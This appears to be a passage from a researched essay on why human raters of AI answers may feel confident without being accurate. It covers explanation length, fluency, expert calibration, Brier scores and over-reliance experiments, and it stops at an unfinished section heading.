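AI systems often explain their answers, and the length of an explanation can affect people's confidence in the answer. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) gave 179 people 40 exam or trivia questions each, along with an AI model's answers, and asked them to estimate the probability that each answer was correct. Some answers came with a long explanation, typically 64 to 115 words depending on the model, and others with a short one of 24 to 34 words. The rest had only a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure", about nine words including the answer.

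Steyvers and colleagues found that people were more confident in an AI's answers when they came with short explanations than with none, and more confident still when the explanations were long. Confidence rose for right and wrong answers alike, and people got no better at telling them apart. The researchers calculated how often a person would rate a right answer as more likely to be correct than a wrong one, where guessing would give 50%. The result was 54% with long explanations and 57% with none, too small a difference to be evidence that either was better.

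Whether processing fluency was the reason is less clear. A hundred words take more effort to read than nine, and the researchers did not measure how easy anything felt. A long explanation may make an answer easier to understand, or people may treat length as a sign of knowledge. The participants also knew little about many of the questions. In the multiple-choice experiments, they chose the AI's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the AI on the same questions. Someone who knew the subject might have found useful evidence in a long explanation.

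Explanations can still be useful for other purposes. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked people to predict how OpenAI's GPT-4 would answer a yes-or-no question after seeing its answer to a related one. People predicted more accurately when they also saw the model's explanation of that answer. But Hong and Roth told participants to predict the model's answer, not to give their own, so the result doesn't show that explanations help people catch a model's mistakes.

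### The ease of the screen and the ease of the text

A rater's ease can come from the interface, such as legible print, a tidy layout or controls that work well. It can also come from the text being rated, such as simple wording, a familiar claim or a fluent explanation. Either can raise the rater's confidence. When a rater compares two answers, a clearer screen makes both easier to read, so it may raise confidence without changing which answer the rater picks. But smoother prose in only one answer can change the pick, and a reward model trained on such picks would then favor smooth prose.

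An awkward interface does not always reduce confidence. In *Response generation, not response execution, influences feelings of rightness in reasoning* (Stewart, Risko and Fugelsang, 2023), 40 students answered 48 logic problems. They first answered as fast as they could by moving a mouse, then rated from 1 to 7 how likely the answer was to be right, and finally took as long as they liked to reconsider. On half the problems, a slowed mouse made answering take about three seconds longer. The average rating was 5.12 with the normal mouse and 5.10 with the slow one. Students were surer of answers they started entering sooner, although the correlation between starting time and rating was weak (−0.17). Their confidence apparently depended on how easily an answer came to mind, rather than how easily they could enter it.

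The surer students were of an answer, the less time they spent reconsidering it, with a correlation of −0.44. If raters behave similarly, ease could lead them to stop checking too early, even when it has no direct effect on what they believe.

Stewart and colleagues describe a memory experiment in which people wrote words with either their usual hand or their other hand. Participants expected to remember fewer of the words they wrote with their other hand, but they remembered just as many.

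A survey question such as "Was the task easy?" can't show whether the ease came from the interface or from the wording of the answers. A developer could separate the two by showing the same answers on two different screens, and then showing plainer and smoother versions of those answers on one screen. The AI summaries in the invented trial of Plain and Summary belong to both categories, because they are part of the interface and also text that the rater reads and may find convincing.

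### Cases where ease changes nothing, or helps

People sometimes ignore how easy a statement is to process when they have another clue to whether it is true. In an experiment from *Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings*, some statements came with pictures that gave no evidence for them but presumably made them easier to process. People judged how true the statements were by whether the source was an expert, a layperson or unknown, and the pictures had no effect. But the researchers note that in earlier work by Unkelbach and Greifeneder, repeating a statement and giving people advice about it each affected how true it seemed, so people don't always ignore ease when they have another clue.

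Ease can also raise people's predictions of how well they will do a task without raising their confidence once they are doing it. Thorne, Smortchkova and colleagues (2022), in *Is Concept Appraisal Modulated by Procedural or Declarative Manipulations?*, taught 41 people to recognize six families of birds. For three of the families, people saw all the pictures of one family together, which tends to feel easier than seeing the families mixed. They overestimated how well they would later recognize birds from these families, but not from the mixed ones. Once they were classifying birds, their confidence was about the same for both sets of families, and so were their ratings of how well they understood the families. Raters' confidence may therefore depend on whether a developer asks for it before or after the raters have tried the task.

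In some experiments, ease went with better performance. Fort and Shulman gave 1,019 people an easy task or a hard one, such as naming two leaders of technology companies or naming eight, then asked them to tell true information from false. People with the easier task reported more ease. Those who reported more ease felt better able to understand current events, and those who felt better able were better at spotting misinformation. The last two findings are correlations, so they may partly reflect that well-informed people find such tasks easy and also recognize false claims. The ease also came from a separate task, so it gave people no particular reason to believe the false claims.

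A smoother task can also make people more accurate. In *High fluency can improve recognition sensitivity based on learned metacognitive expectations*, Esser, Lustig and Haider (2022) trained people on a repeating sequence of 12 key presses, with prompts at steady intervals in some blocks and irregular intervals in others. Afterwards, the 26 people in the analysis were better at telling the old sequence from new ones when the timing was steady, and they showed no general tendency to call sequences old. The researchers suggest that steady timing lets people notice small differences in how they respond. Legible text might similarly help a rater notice small differences between answers, which is a good reason to make an interface clear.

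### Hard-to-read fonts

If ease can make people careless, they might think more carefully when a task feels difficult. In 2007, Alter, Oppenheimer, Epley and Eyre reported evidence for this from an experiment with the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of three math problems with tempting wrong answers. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Forty Princeton students took the test, and those who saw it in a hard-to-read font solved an average of 2.45 problems, compared with 1.90 for those who saw a normal font. The result appeared in at least three bestselling books.

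The finding that a hard-to-read font helps people solve math problems did not replicate. *Disfluent Fonts Don't Help People Solve Math Problems* (Meyer, Frederick and colleagues, 2015) pooled the original experiment with 16 replication attempts, for a total of 7,367 people. Only the original experiment had found a significant benefit. Across all the experiments, people solved an average of 1.43 problems with the normal font and 1.42 with the hard one. The 95% confidence interval for the hard font's effect ran from 0.06 fewer problems solved to 0.05 more, which rules out a gain close to the original 0.55.

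Meyer and colleagues traced that benefit to a single problem, which asks how long 100 machines need to make 100 widgets if 5 machines make 5 widgets in 5 minutes. Sixteen of the 20 students with the hard font solved it, but only 4 of the 20 with the normal font did. In a separate sample of 300 Princeton students, half solved it. So the students with the normal font had probably done unusually badly by chance, which made the hard font look helpful.

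Alter and two of the original co-authors later proposed that hard fonts help only people who are able enough to benefit from thinking longer. Meyer and colleagues tested this on the 2,145 people who could solve all three problems after being told that the tempting answers were wrong. Before that hint, these people averaged 2.46 correct answers with the normal font and 2.45 with the hard one. Sirota, Theodoropoulou and Juanchich (2020), in *Disfluent fonts do not help people to solve math and non-math problems*, also found no benefit, regardless of people's skill with numbers.

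Hard fonts slowed people down slightly, from about 50 seconds to 53, but the extra time may have gone into making out the letters. Meyer and colleagues think hard fonts may help people remember what they read, since slower reading can aid memory, though experiments have had mixed results. But a rater deciding which of two answers is correct needs to reason about them, and the pooled result gives no reason to expect hard fonts to improve that reasoning.

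Discomfort is therefore no better evidence of accuracy than comfort. A rater who finds an interface tiring may be checking each claim carefully or struggling with small gray print. The physics students' extra effort was part of a better way of learning, whereas a hard-to-read font only adds work. Some interfaces make raters commit to their own answer before they see the AI's. This at least directs the extra effort at the question itself, but a developer would still have to test whether it makes raters' judgments more accurate.

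## Why experts can be confident without being accurate

A developer who worries that raters mistake ease for correctness may hire experts, such as doctors to judge medical answers. Experts tend to be better than other people at estimating facts in their own field, but their confidence is a weak guide to which of their judgments are right and which experts are most accurate. Confidence is more trustworthy in jobs where people get quick, clear feedback on many similar judgments, and raters seldom get such feedback.

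### More information, more confidence

Plous's *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making* describes an experiment that the psychologist Stuart Oskamp published in 1965. Eight clinical psychologists, 18 psychology graduate students and six undergraduates read a four-part case study of "Joseph Kidd", a 29-year-old war veteran. The parts covered his current job, his childhood, his school and college years, and his time in the army and afterwards. After each part, the 32 judges answered the same 25 questions about his personality and estimated the chance that each answer was right. Every question had five options, so guessing would give 20% correct.

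After the first part, the judges got 26% of the questions right, and their average confidence was 33%. As they read more, their confidence kept rising, but accuracy did not improve significantly. By the end, more than 90% of them were overconfident. The psychologists did not differ significantly from the students, but there were only eight psychologists, so Oskamp could have missed a moderate difference. The scores were also close to guessing, which suggests that the case study contained little that would help even well-trained judges answer the questions.

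Doctors can also be confident without being accurate. Aiyer, Higham and Yeung, in *Confidence and Certainty in Medical Diagnoses within Acute Healthcare*, reviewed 77 studies and found that clinicians became more confident when they received extra information about a patient, even if it had no diagnostic value. They conclude that confidence depends more on years of experience and the amount of information, while accuracy depends more on medical knowledge and the quality of the information.

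Kahneman and Klein explain in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) that people often feel confident because their information fits together, regardless of its quality. Several weak clues that repeat one another can therefore make someone very sure. A rater who reads an AI system's answer, explanation and summary may feel that three pieces of evidence support the same conclusion, although one model wrote all three and may have made the same mistake in each.

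### Interviews that felt useful

Extra information can also make judgments worse. In the first experiment in *Belief in the unstructured interview* (Dana, Dawes and Peterson, 2013), 76 Carnegie Mellon students each interviewed another student for 20 minutes and then predicted that student's grade average for a semester. Most also made a prediction for a student they had not interviewed. For both predictions, they knew the student's earlier grade average, and the researchers told them that this average was the best statistical predictor available.

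Predictions correlated 0.31 with the actual grades when there had been an interview and 0.61 when there had not. Students who repeated the earlier average as their prediction would have done better than the interviewers, with a correlation of 0.65. Dana and colleagues think the interviews distracted people from the earlier average, which was the one good clue.

After a break halfway through some of the interviews, the interviewee secretly answered yes or no according to the first letters of the last two words in each question, so the answers had nothing to do with the truth. These interviews went much like the others. Afterwards, the interviewers rated their agreement that they had learned something valuable at 3.31 out of 4, compared with 3.00 after truthful yes-or-no interviews. The difference could easily be chance, but the interviewers showed no sign of finding the interviews with meaningless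 answers less useful.

In a second experiment, 64 students watched recorded interviews instead of conducting them. Their predictions were about as accurate with an interview (a correlation of 0.28) as without one (0.26). The researchers then told them that half of the recordings contained random answers. Of the 32 people who had watched one of these, 19 still thought it was genuine. When Dana and colleagues described the options to another 169 students, 57% ranked a random interview above no interview for making accurate predictions.

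These were students, not experienced recruiters, and the first experiment had only seven grade averages to predict. Evidence from professionals is at least consistent with these findings. In 1979, a new law forced a Texas medical school to admit 50 applicants it had rejected largely because of interview impressions. After their training and one further year, they had done about as well as the students the school had originally chosen.

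The survey answers in the first two experiments also show how much the wording of a question can matter. In the combined data, people who said the interview had given them valuable information predicted grades somewhat better than people who did not. But in the second experiment, people who felt they could "infer a lot" about the student were less accurate than those who didn't, although the two questions sound alike. A developer who saw only the first result might decide to keep the interviews, even though they made predictions less accurate overall.

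### Calibration and resolution

Researchers distinguish between the calibration and the resolution of a person's confidence. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the share of judgments that are correct. For example, a perfectly calibrated rater is right on 70% of the judgments made with 70% confidence. Resolution is how well confidence separates the rater's correct judgments from the incorrect ones.

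Suppose a rater makes *N* judgments. Let *f*ᵢ be the stated confidence in judgment *i*, as a number from 0 to 1, and let *o*ᵢ be 1 if the judgment is correct and 0 if it is not. The simplest measure of calibration is then

overconfidence = mean of *f*ᵢ − mean of *o*ᵢ,

or mean confidence minus the proportion correct. Someone who is 80% confident on average but right 60% of the time is overconfident by 20 percentage points.

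The difference between mean confidence and accuracy can hide errors that cancel out. Plous gives the example of a person who is 60% confident in half of their judgments and 100% confident in the other half, but is right 80% of the time in both halves. Mean confidence and accuracy are both 80%, so the difference is zero. But this person is underconfident in the first half and overconfident in the second, and their confidence doesn't help identify which judgments are correct.

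The Brier score, named after the statistician Glenn Brier, avoids this problem by measuring the error in each statement of confidence before averaging:

Brier score = (1/*N*) Σ (*f*ᵢ − *o*ᵢ)².

A lower score is better. Someone who is completely sure and always right scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. To split the score into parts, sort the judgments by stated confidence. Let *n*ₖ be the number of judgments made at confidence level *f*ₖ, *p*ₖ the share of these that are correct, and *p* the share of all judgments that are correct. Then

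Brier score = (1/*N*) Σ *n*ₖ(*f*ₖ − *p*ₖ)² − (1/*N*) Σ *n*ₖ(*p*ₖ − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

The score has three parts. The first is calibration error. The second is resolution, which lowers the score because it is desirable. The third depends only on how often the rater is right.

The formula follows from looking at one confidence level at a time. At level *f*ₖ, a share *p*ₖ of the judgments are correct. The confidence misses by 1 − *f*ₖ for those judgments and by *f*ₖ for the rest, so the average squared miss is *p*ₖ(1 − *f*ₖ)² + (1 − *p*ₖ)*f*ₖ², which simplifies to (*f*ₖ − *p*ₖ)² + *p*ₖ(1 − *p*ₖ). Averaged over all levels, the first term is the calibration error and the second is *p*(1 − *p*) minus the variance of *p*ₖ. That variance is the resolution.

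In an invented example, three groups of raters each get 70% of their judgments right. Group A always says it is 70% sure, and Group B always says 90%. Group C says it is 100% sure of half its judgments, of which 90% are correct, and 80% sure of the other half, of which 50% are correct.

| | Group A | Group B | Group C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Mean confidence | 70% | 90% | 90% |
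| Overconfidence (percentage points) | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Calibration error | 0 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Resolution | 0 | 0 | 0.04 |
| *p*(1 − *p*) | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Brier score | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.22 |

Groups A and B are equally accurate, but B would score higher in a survey about confidence. If the Summary interface turned raters like those in Group A into raters like those in Group B, the developer would see confidence rise by 20 points, but accuracy would not improve.

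Group C is as overconfident as Group B, but its confidence is much more useful. A developer with reference answers for some of the judgments could learn to read C's "100%" as 90% and its "80%" as 50%, which would lower the Brier score to 0.17. The developer could also get a second opinion on the judgments where C said 80%. Lowering B's confidence from 90% to 70% would make it match the group's overall accuracy, but the developer still wouldn't know which judgments to check.

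### Doctors on easy and hard cases

Experts often fail to lower their confidence enough when a case is hard. In one experiment, 118 American internists each diagnosed four written cases. They were right on 55.3% of the easier cases and only 5.8% of the harder ones, yet their average confidence was 7.2 out of 10 on the easier cases and 6.4 on the harder ones. A confidence of 6.4 seems far too high for people who were right about one time in 17, though we can't say exactly how overconfident they were, because a rating out of 10 isn't a stated probability. The more confident doctors were, the fewer additional tests they asked for, so confidence could have kept them from discovering a mistake.

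Results like these depend strongly on the choice of cases, and a researcher who picks very hard ones will tend to find overconfidence. According to Plous, Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff found in the 1970s that people were most overconfident when they did little better than chance, and often underconfident when they were right more than 80% of the time. In one of their experiments, people judging whether children's drawings came from Europe or Asia were right 53% of the time, with an average confidence of 68%.

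Lakhlifi, Kouzy and colleagues (2025), in *Physicians' metacognition in medical decision-making*, tried to use more realistic cases. They gave 52 physicians in France 60 short descriptions of patients with headaches and asked whether each patient needed tests within 24 hours. The right answer came from official guidelines, which list warning signs such as fever or a stiff neck. The physicians marked their confidence in each decision on a line from 50% (random guessing) to 100% (complete certainty).

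The physicians were right 78.6% of the time and 87.5% confident on average, so they were overconfident by about nine points. They were typically only four points more confident in their correct decisions than in their incorrect ones. When they wrongly decided that an urgent case could wait, they were still about 84% confident. Descriptions with a single warning sign were the hardest. For a typical one, only 58% of the physicians answered correctly, compared with 87% for a typical description with no warning signs. The number of warning signs had no significant effect on their confidence.

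At the end, Lakhlifi and colleagues asked the physicians to estimate what share of the cases they had got right. The estimates were about ten points too low on average. The physicians were thus overconfident about single decisions but underconfident about their overall performance. A developer who asks raters about their confidence only in a final survey can't assume that the answers match how confident they felt about each item.

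Among these 52 physicians, average confidence had no significant correlation with accuracy. *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy* reports a similar result for doctors training in internal medicine. Their average confidence explained only 3% of the variation in average accuracy (a correlation of about 0.17), so it was little help in identifying the most accurate doctors. But they did have some sense of which cases were hard, since they rated the cases they diagnosed correctly as less complex than the ones they got wrong and said they had put less effort into them.

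Asking experts how difficult a case is may sometimes be a better guide to their accuracy than asking how confident they are. In *Impact of Diagnostic Confidence, Perceived Difficulty, and Clinical Experience*, doctors tried to recognize melanoma, a skin cancer, on patients' faces. Their accuracy roughly tracked their difficulty ratings but did not seem to track their confidence. They always correctly diagnosed many of the lesions they called easy, even when they said they were not confident.

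### Larger collections of studies

A single experiment with a few dozen doctors can easily miss a weak relationship, so pooling studies helps. *A Meta-Analysis of Confidence and Judgment Accuracy in Clinical Decision Making* (Miller, Spengler and Spengler, 2015) combined 36 studies, with a total of 1,485 clinicians making judgments about mental health or psychological questions. The correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.15, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.06 to 0.24. Confidence was therefore somewhat informative about accuracy, and the researchers note that this is more than many in their field had assumed. They also found signs that small studies were more likely to be published if their results were weak or negative, so the true correlation may be somewhat higher.

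The relationship between confidence and accuracy was weakest when clinicians made repeated judgments and stronger when they worked from written material. Rating AI outputs usually involves both, so it isn't obvious whether raters' confidence should predict their accuracy better or worse than the average clinician's does.

Psychology experiments with ordinary participants give a similar figure. Jin, Verhaeghen and Rahnev (2022), in *Across-subject correlation between confidence and accuracy*, analyzed 213 datasets with 9,132 people, most of whom made hundreds of simple judgments about what they saw or remembered. The correlation between a person's average confidence and average accuracy was 0.22. By the formula given earlier, the more confident of two participants would be the more accurate about 57% of the time.

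The correlation was 0.35 for memory tasks and 0.13 for perception tasks. It was 0.26 when people chose from a few levels of confidence and 0.08 when they marked their confidence on a continuous line. All these correlations compare people, so they don't measure resolution.

### Reputation and experience

Developers may judge experts by their qualifications and reputation instead of asking them how confident they are. In *Expert Status and Performance*, Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011) tested this approach with 123 experts in fields such as medicine, ecology and animal health, at six workshops in Australia and New Zealand. After brief introductions, each participant privately rated, from 0 to 10, how well they and everyone else would do on questions about their field. They then estimated five to ten quantities, which the researchers could check against sources such as results that were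 not yet published.

People largely agreed about who the best experts were. Their ratings of themselves closely matched their colleagues' ratings of them, with correlations from 0.68 to 0.94. This was true even in workshops where most participants had never met and had heard only about a minute from each person. People with more years of experience also tended to get higher ratings.

The ratings predicted accuracy much less well. Their correlation with accuracy ranged from −0.22 to 0.39 in the first round, and none of the six correlations was statistically significant. But each workshop had only 13 to 25 people, so only a fairly strong relationship would have been significant. The six correlations average about 0.17, close to the figures for confidence in the larger collections of studies. Reputation may therefore have been slightly informative, but it wasn't a reliable way to find the most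 accurate participants. Burgman and colleagues write that testing participants is the only way to identify them.

The participants then saw one another's estimates, and in most workshops they also discussed them before answering again in private. Average accuracy improved in all six workshops. In most of them, the average of the group's new answers was about as accurate as, or more accurate than, the first answers of its most highly regarded member. A developer with several moderately qualified experts may therefore get better answers by combining their judgments than by relying on the most eminent one.

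Later studies have mostly found that credentials are a poor guide to accuracy. *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* describes a test in which 76 people answered questions about the Great Barrier Reef. Their accuracy did not clearly differ by age, title or employer, or by whether anyone had asked them for expert advice on the reef before. There was some evidence that people who had published at least one report or paper were better calibrated.

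In *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups*, participants estimated whether published research findings would hold up when other scientists repeated the work. Accuracy had no detectable relationship with education, publications or experience, but it was related to numeracy test scores and to participants' ratings of their own expertise in statistics. It may therefore be worth asking people about a specific, relevant skill. The more accurate participants were also more likely to say that a claim was outside their area.

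Working in their own area may even make researchers too optimistic. *Can cancer researchers accurately judge whether preclinical reports will reproduce?* compared researchers' forecasts about studies in their specialty with forecasts about other cancer studies. They gave a 75% or higher chance of success in 63% of forecasts within their specialty, compared with 51% outside it. The forecasts within their specialty were, if anything, slightly less accurate, though the difference could be due to chance.

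### When expert intuition is reliable

Some experts make very good judgments without being able to say how. Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein tried to work out when to trust these experts. Kahneman was known for experiments that exposed errors in judgment, and Klein had spent much of his career studying skilled professionals at work. They expected to disagree but mostly agreed about when intuition works.

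In his early research, Klein found that commanders of firefighting crews usually thought of only one plan, although he had expected them to compare two. They recognized the kind of fire they were facing, thought of a plan that suited it, and imagined carrying it out to see if it would work. If they spotted a problem, they changed the plan or considered the next most plausible one. More than ten years of experience had taught them to notice, for example, signs that a house was about to collapse.

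Some nurses who cared for newborns could tell that a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before blood tests showed it, but at first they couldn't explain how. Researchers asked them about specific cases and found a set of signs, some of which had not appeared in the medical literature. A few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. The researchers then used the signs to train new nurses. So a rater who can't explain a judgment is not necessarily guessing.

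As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell who would do well. Statistics from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value. Yet he still felt he understood each candidate as well as before, which he called the illusion of validity.

Kahneman and Klein conclude that intuition becomes skilled only under two conditions. The situation must contain valid cues, meaning signs reliably related to the right answer, and people must have a good opportunity to learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback. Burning buildings and sick babies provide such cues, and experienced firefighters and nurses have seen many such cases. Stock prices and political events decades away are close to unpredictable from the information people have, so practice does not help much.

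Calibration also seems to improve with feedback. Plous reports that weather forecasters' predictions of rain were almost perfectly calibrated, and that expert bridge players and professional oddsmakers show little or no overconfidence. All three groups regularly learn how their judgments turned out. By comparison, doctors who estimated the chance that patients had pneumonia were much too sure. Kahneman and Klein note that forecasters and engineers also tend to refuse questions outside their expertise, which suggests that clear feedback teaches people where their skill ends.

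Even valid cues don't guarantee consistent judgments. In a 1970 study by Lewis Goldberg, 29 clinicians used personality tests to decide whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. Goldberg built a statistical model of how each clinician weighed the test scores, then used it to classify new cases. The models were nearly always more accurate than the clinicians they were based on, probably because each model applied the clinician's approach every time, while the clinician sometimes departed from it. Someone who sees each case only once has little chance of noticing this inconsistency.

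A skilled intuition feels much like an unskilled one to the person having it. Kahneman and Klein therefore recommend judging an intuition by whether the task has valid cues and whether the person has had a chance to learn them, rather than by how sure the person feels.

### Whether raters meet the two conditions

How well rating work meets the first condition depends on the question and what the interface shows. A programmer can often find a bug by reading the code or running it, and a mathematician can check each step of a proof. But an answer that cites an invented court case may look just like one that cites a real one. A lawyer might recognize the fake, but a rater who doesn't know the case and can't look it up has no valid cue to learn, no matter how many answers they read.

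Even when valid cues exist, the second condition is a problem because a rater may judge thousands of answers but seldom gets feedback on those judgments. With practice, the rater may become faster and more comfortable without becoming more accurate. Since confidence seems to grow with experience even when knowledge doesn't, long-serving raters could be especially sure of judgments that nobody has checked.

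People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century doctor who was good at predicting which patients would develop typhoid. He felt patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, so he spread the disease and made his own predictions come true. Something similar could happen if a company told raters only how often they agreed with one another, because raters who all preferred confident-sounding wrong answers would be told they were doing well.

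Experts' skill may also not transfer to rating. Kahneman and Klein observe that professionals are usually good at some of their tasks and poor at others, and find it hard to tell which are which. Auditors, for example, may be skilled at checking accounts receivable but much worse at spotting signs of fraud. An experienced doctor has learned from patients who came back better or worse. Choosing between two written answers to a stranger's question requires much of the same knowledge, but the doctor can't examine the stranger and won't find out what happened to them. The doctor may still feel the confidence they gained from treating patients.

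Developers can improve both conditions to some extent. Showing raters the source documents gives them cues that the answers alone lack. Including some questions with known answers, and promptly telling raters how they did, gives them a chance to learn. Aiyer and colleagues found that feedback during training improved doctors' calibration in some studies, as did asking doctors to consider other diagnoses. Simply telling them to reflect on their decisions did not seem to help. In the laboratory datasets that Jin and colleagues analyzed, feedback after each judgment made no significant difference to how well confidence identified the more accurate people. So developers who give raters regular feedback would still need to measure their accuracy.

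## Studies that measured both how raters felt and how accurate they were

Some experiments on AI help have measured both what people thought of the help and how accurate their judgments were with it. People usually liked having help, and an AI that was mostly right made them more accurate on average. But their opinions poorly predicted which design let them catch the AI's mistakes, and their confidence often rose whether or not the AI was correct.

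### Two kinds of explanation

Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, showed people pictures of 24 meals and asked whether fat made up at least a certain share of the nutrients in each. Of the 102 people in the analysis, 18 worked without AI, 19 saw only a simulated AI's suggested answers, and 65 saw the suggestions with explanations. The suggestions were right 75% of the time.

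Each of the 65 people saw two kinds of explanation, each for 12 meals. One kind showed four pictures of meals that the AI considered similar. The other listed the main ingredients it had recognized. Either kind could reveal the AI's mistakes. For example, when the AI mistook churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, the four pictures showed fries.

People who saw explanations rated the AI as more helpful than those who saw only suggestions (3.78 out of 5, against 3.26) and trusted it more. They also answered more accurately (74% correct, against 68%). People without AI got 46% right, slightly worse than guessing.

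Opinions were less useful for choosing between the two kinds of explanation:

| | Similar pictures | Ingredient lists |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people who preferred it | 37% | 63% |
| Trust (1 to 5) | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Accuracy when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

Most people preferred the ingredient lists, but they overruled the AI's mistakes more often with the pictures. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly, because the AI was right on three-quarters of the meals, and people did slightly better on those with the lists. A developer who chose the more popular format would have lost little average accuracy, but raters would have accepted more of the AI's mistakes. However, 48% is about what people achieved without AI, so the lists did not clearly make people less accurate than working alone.

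People's preference also depended on what they were doing. In a separate experiment, 183 people predicted what the AI would decide instead of answering for themselves, and 62% of them preferred the pictures. So did eight of the 11 people who did the original task while thinking aloud. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that predicting the AI's answers and thinking aloud both make people study explanations they would otherwise skim. They repeated the two online experiments and got the same main results, so the reversal is probably not due to chance. A developer who asks raters to think aloud while using a new interface may therefore hear them praise a design they would not prefer in ordinary work.

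### Following the AI when it is wrong

Over-reliance means following an aid when it is wrong and so doing worse than without it. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, looked for designs that reduce over-reliance. They showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavor. People chose both ingredients from lists of about ten.

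The researchers again simulated the AI, which let them control its mistakes. It was correct for 75% of the meals. When it was wrong, it had missed the main source of carbohydrates, so it suggested replacing something else. Each person used two of the designs, with 12 scored meals per design, and rated each design afterwards.

Two of the designs showed the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. One of these also said how confident the AI was whenever it was unsure. Three other designs tried to make people think first:

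- People saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button.
- People gave their own answer, then saw the suggestion and could change their mind.
- People waited 30 seconds for the suggestion to appear.

The researchers call these three designs cognitive forcing functions. The idea comes from fields such as medicine, where checklists and pauses before a diagnosis interrupt a doctor's first impression. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another, and neither did the two immediate ones, so the results below pool the designs within each group.

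| | No AI | Immediate designs | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the main carbohydrate source, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| "I would like to use this system frequently" (1 to 5) | 3.13 | 3.78 | 3.62 |
| "I found this task difficult" (1 to 5) | 3.66 | 2.86 | 2.84 |
| "The system was complex" (1 to 5) | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |

The results are clear evidence that people over-relied on the AI. On the meals that the AI got wrong, people working alone found the right ingredient about half the time, but people who immediately saw the AI's suggestion almost never did. They picked the same wrong ingredient as the AI 64% of the time. The forcing designs lowered that to 48%, but people still did worse than with no AI.

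### Why the average hides the problem

The forcing designs more than tripled accuracy on the AI's mistakes, yet overall accuracy barely changed. To see why, let *q* be the share of the AI's suggestions that are right, *r* people's accuracy when it is right, and *w* their accuracy when it is wrong. Then

overall accuracy = *qr* + (1 − *q*)*w*.

For the immediate designs, overall accuracy was 56%, *q* was 0.75 and *w* was 8%, so *r* must have been about 72%. The same calculation gives about 67% for the forcing designs. Making people think first therefore seems to have caused some under-reliance, lowering accuracy by about five points when the AI was right. It raised accuracy by 19 points when the AI was wrong, but the AI was wrong about only a quarter of the meals.

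The formula also gives a rough idea of what would happen with a better or worse AI:

| AI suggestions that are right | Accuracy, immediate designs | Accuracy, forcing designs |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40% | 47% |
| 75% | 56% | 57% |
| 90% | 66% | 63% |

If the AI were right half the time, people using the immediate designs would do slightly worse than the 42% that people achieved alone. If it were right 90% of the time, people using the immediate designs would do better. These estimates assume that people would treat right and wrong suggestions as they did in the experiment, but in practice they would probably grow wary of an AI that was often wrong.

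If a company only needs as many correct answers as possible, overall accuracy is the right measure. But if it hires raters to correct an AI, the right measure is their accuracy on the items the AI gets wrong, because on the other items the company could have accepted the AI's suggestion without paying anyone to check it.

### What people thought of the forcing designs

Working without AI was the condition people liked least and found hardest. They were also least accurate overall in that condition, so their preference matched their average accuracy. But on the meals where the AI was wrong, they were most accurate in the condition they liked least.

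It is less certain that people disliked the forcing designs. The abstract of the 2021 paper reports that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, but the detailed results are weaker. People found the forcing designs significantly more complex than the immediate ones, but the differences in liking and trust could easily be chance, and people found the task equally difficult with both. Other researchers have since repeated the abstract's stronger claim. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), for instance, says the experiment showed that people often found the most effective designs frustrating, although the questionnaire had no question about frustration.

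Comparing individual people's ratings with their accuracy gives better evidence of a conflict. People who trusted the AI more, or liked the system more, were less accurate when the AI was wrong. People who found the task more difficult were more accurate when the AI was wrong and less accurate when it was right. However, these correlations partly reflect differences between the designs, not just between people. For example, people who worked without AI found the task hard and did well on the meals that the AI would have got wrong.

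Buçinca and colleagues also split people by need for cognition, a measure of how much someone enjoys demanding thinking. With forcing designs, both halves got better at finding the main carbohydrate source when the AI was wrong, from 8% to 29% in the upper half and from 9% to 26% in the lower half. Only the upper half got significantly better at the complete answer, which also required the best replacement. Yet the upper half, which had gained most, liked the forcing designs less than the immediate ones (3.44 against 3.75), while the lower half liked the two kinds about equally.

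The experiment used one low-stakes task, and forcing designs do not always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three such designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations. Experts may also rely too little on AI advice. *Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) describes studies in which radiologists who had to answer first used the AI's advice less, even when it was more accurate than they were.

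Le and colleagues tested another way to make people think, which was to give them evidence without a recommendation. People judged whether a house would sell for a low, medium or high price. Some saw the AI's prediction and the evidence for it. Others saw no prediction, but saw how evidence such as the house's age and location counted for or against each price. The second group made better judgments, as measured by the Brier score, and relied less on the AI when it was wrong. They were also slightly more likely to go against it when it was right.

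### More confidence and different labels

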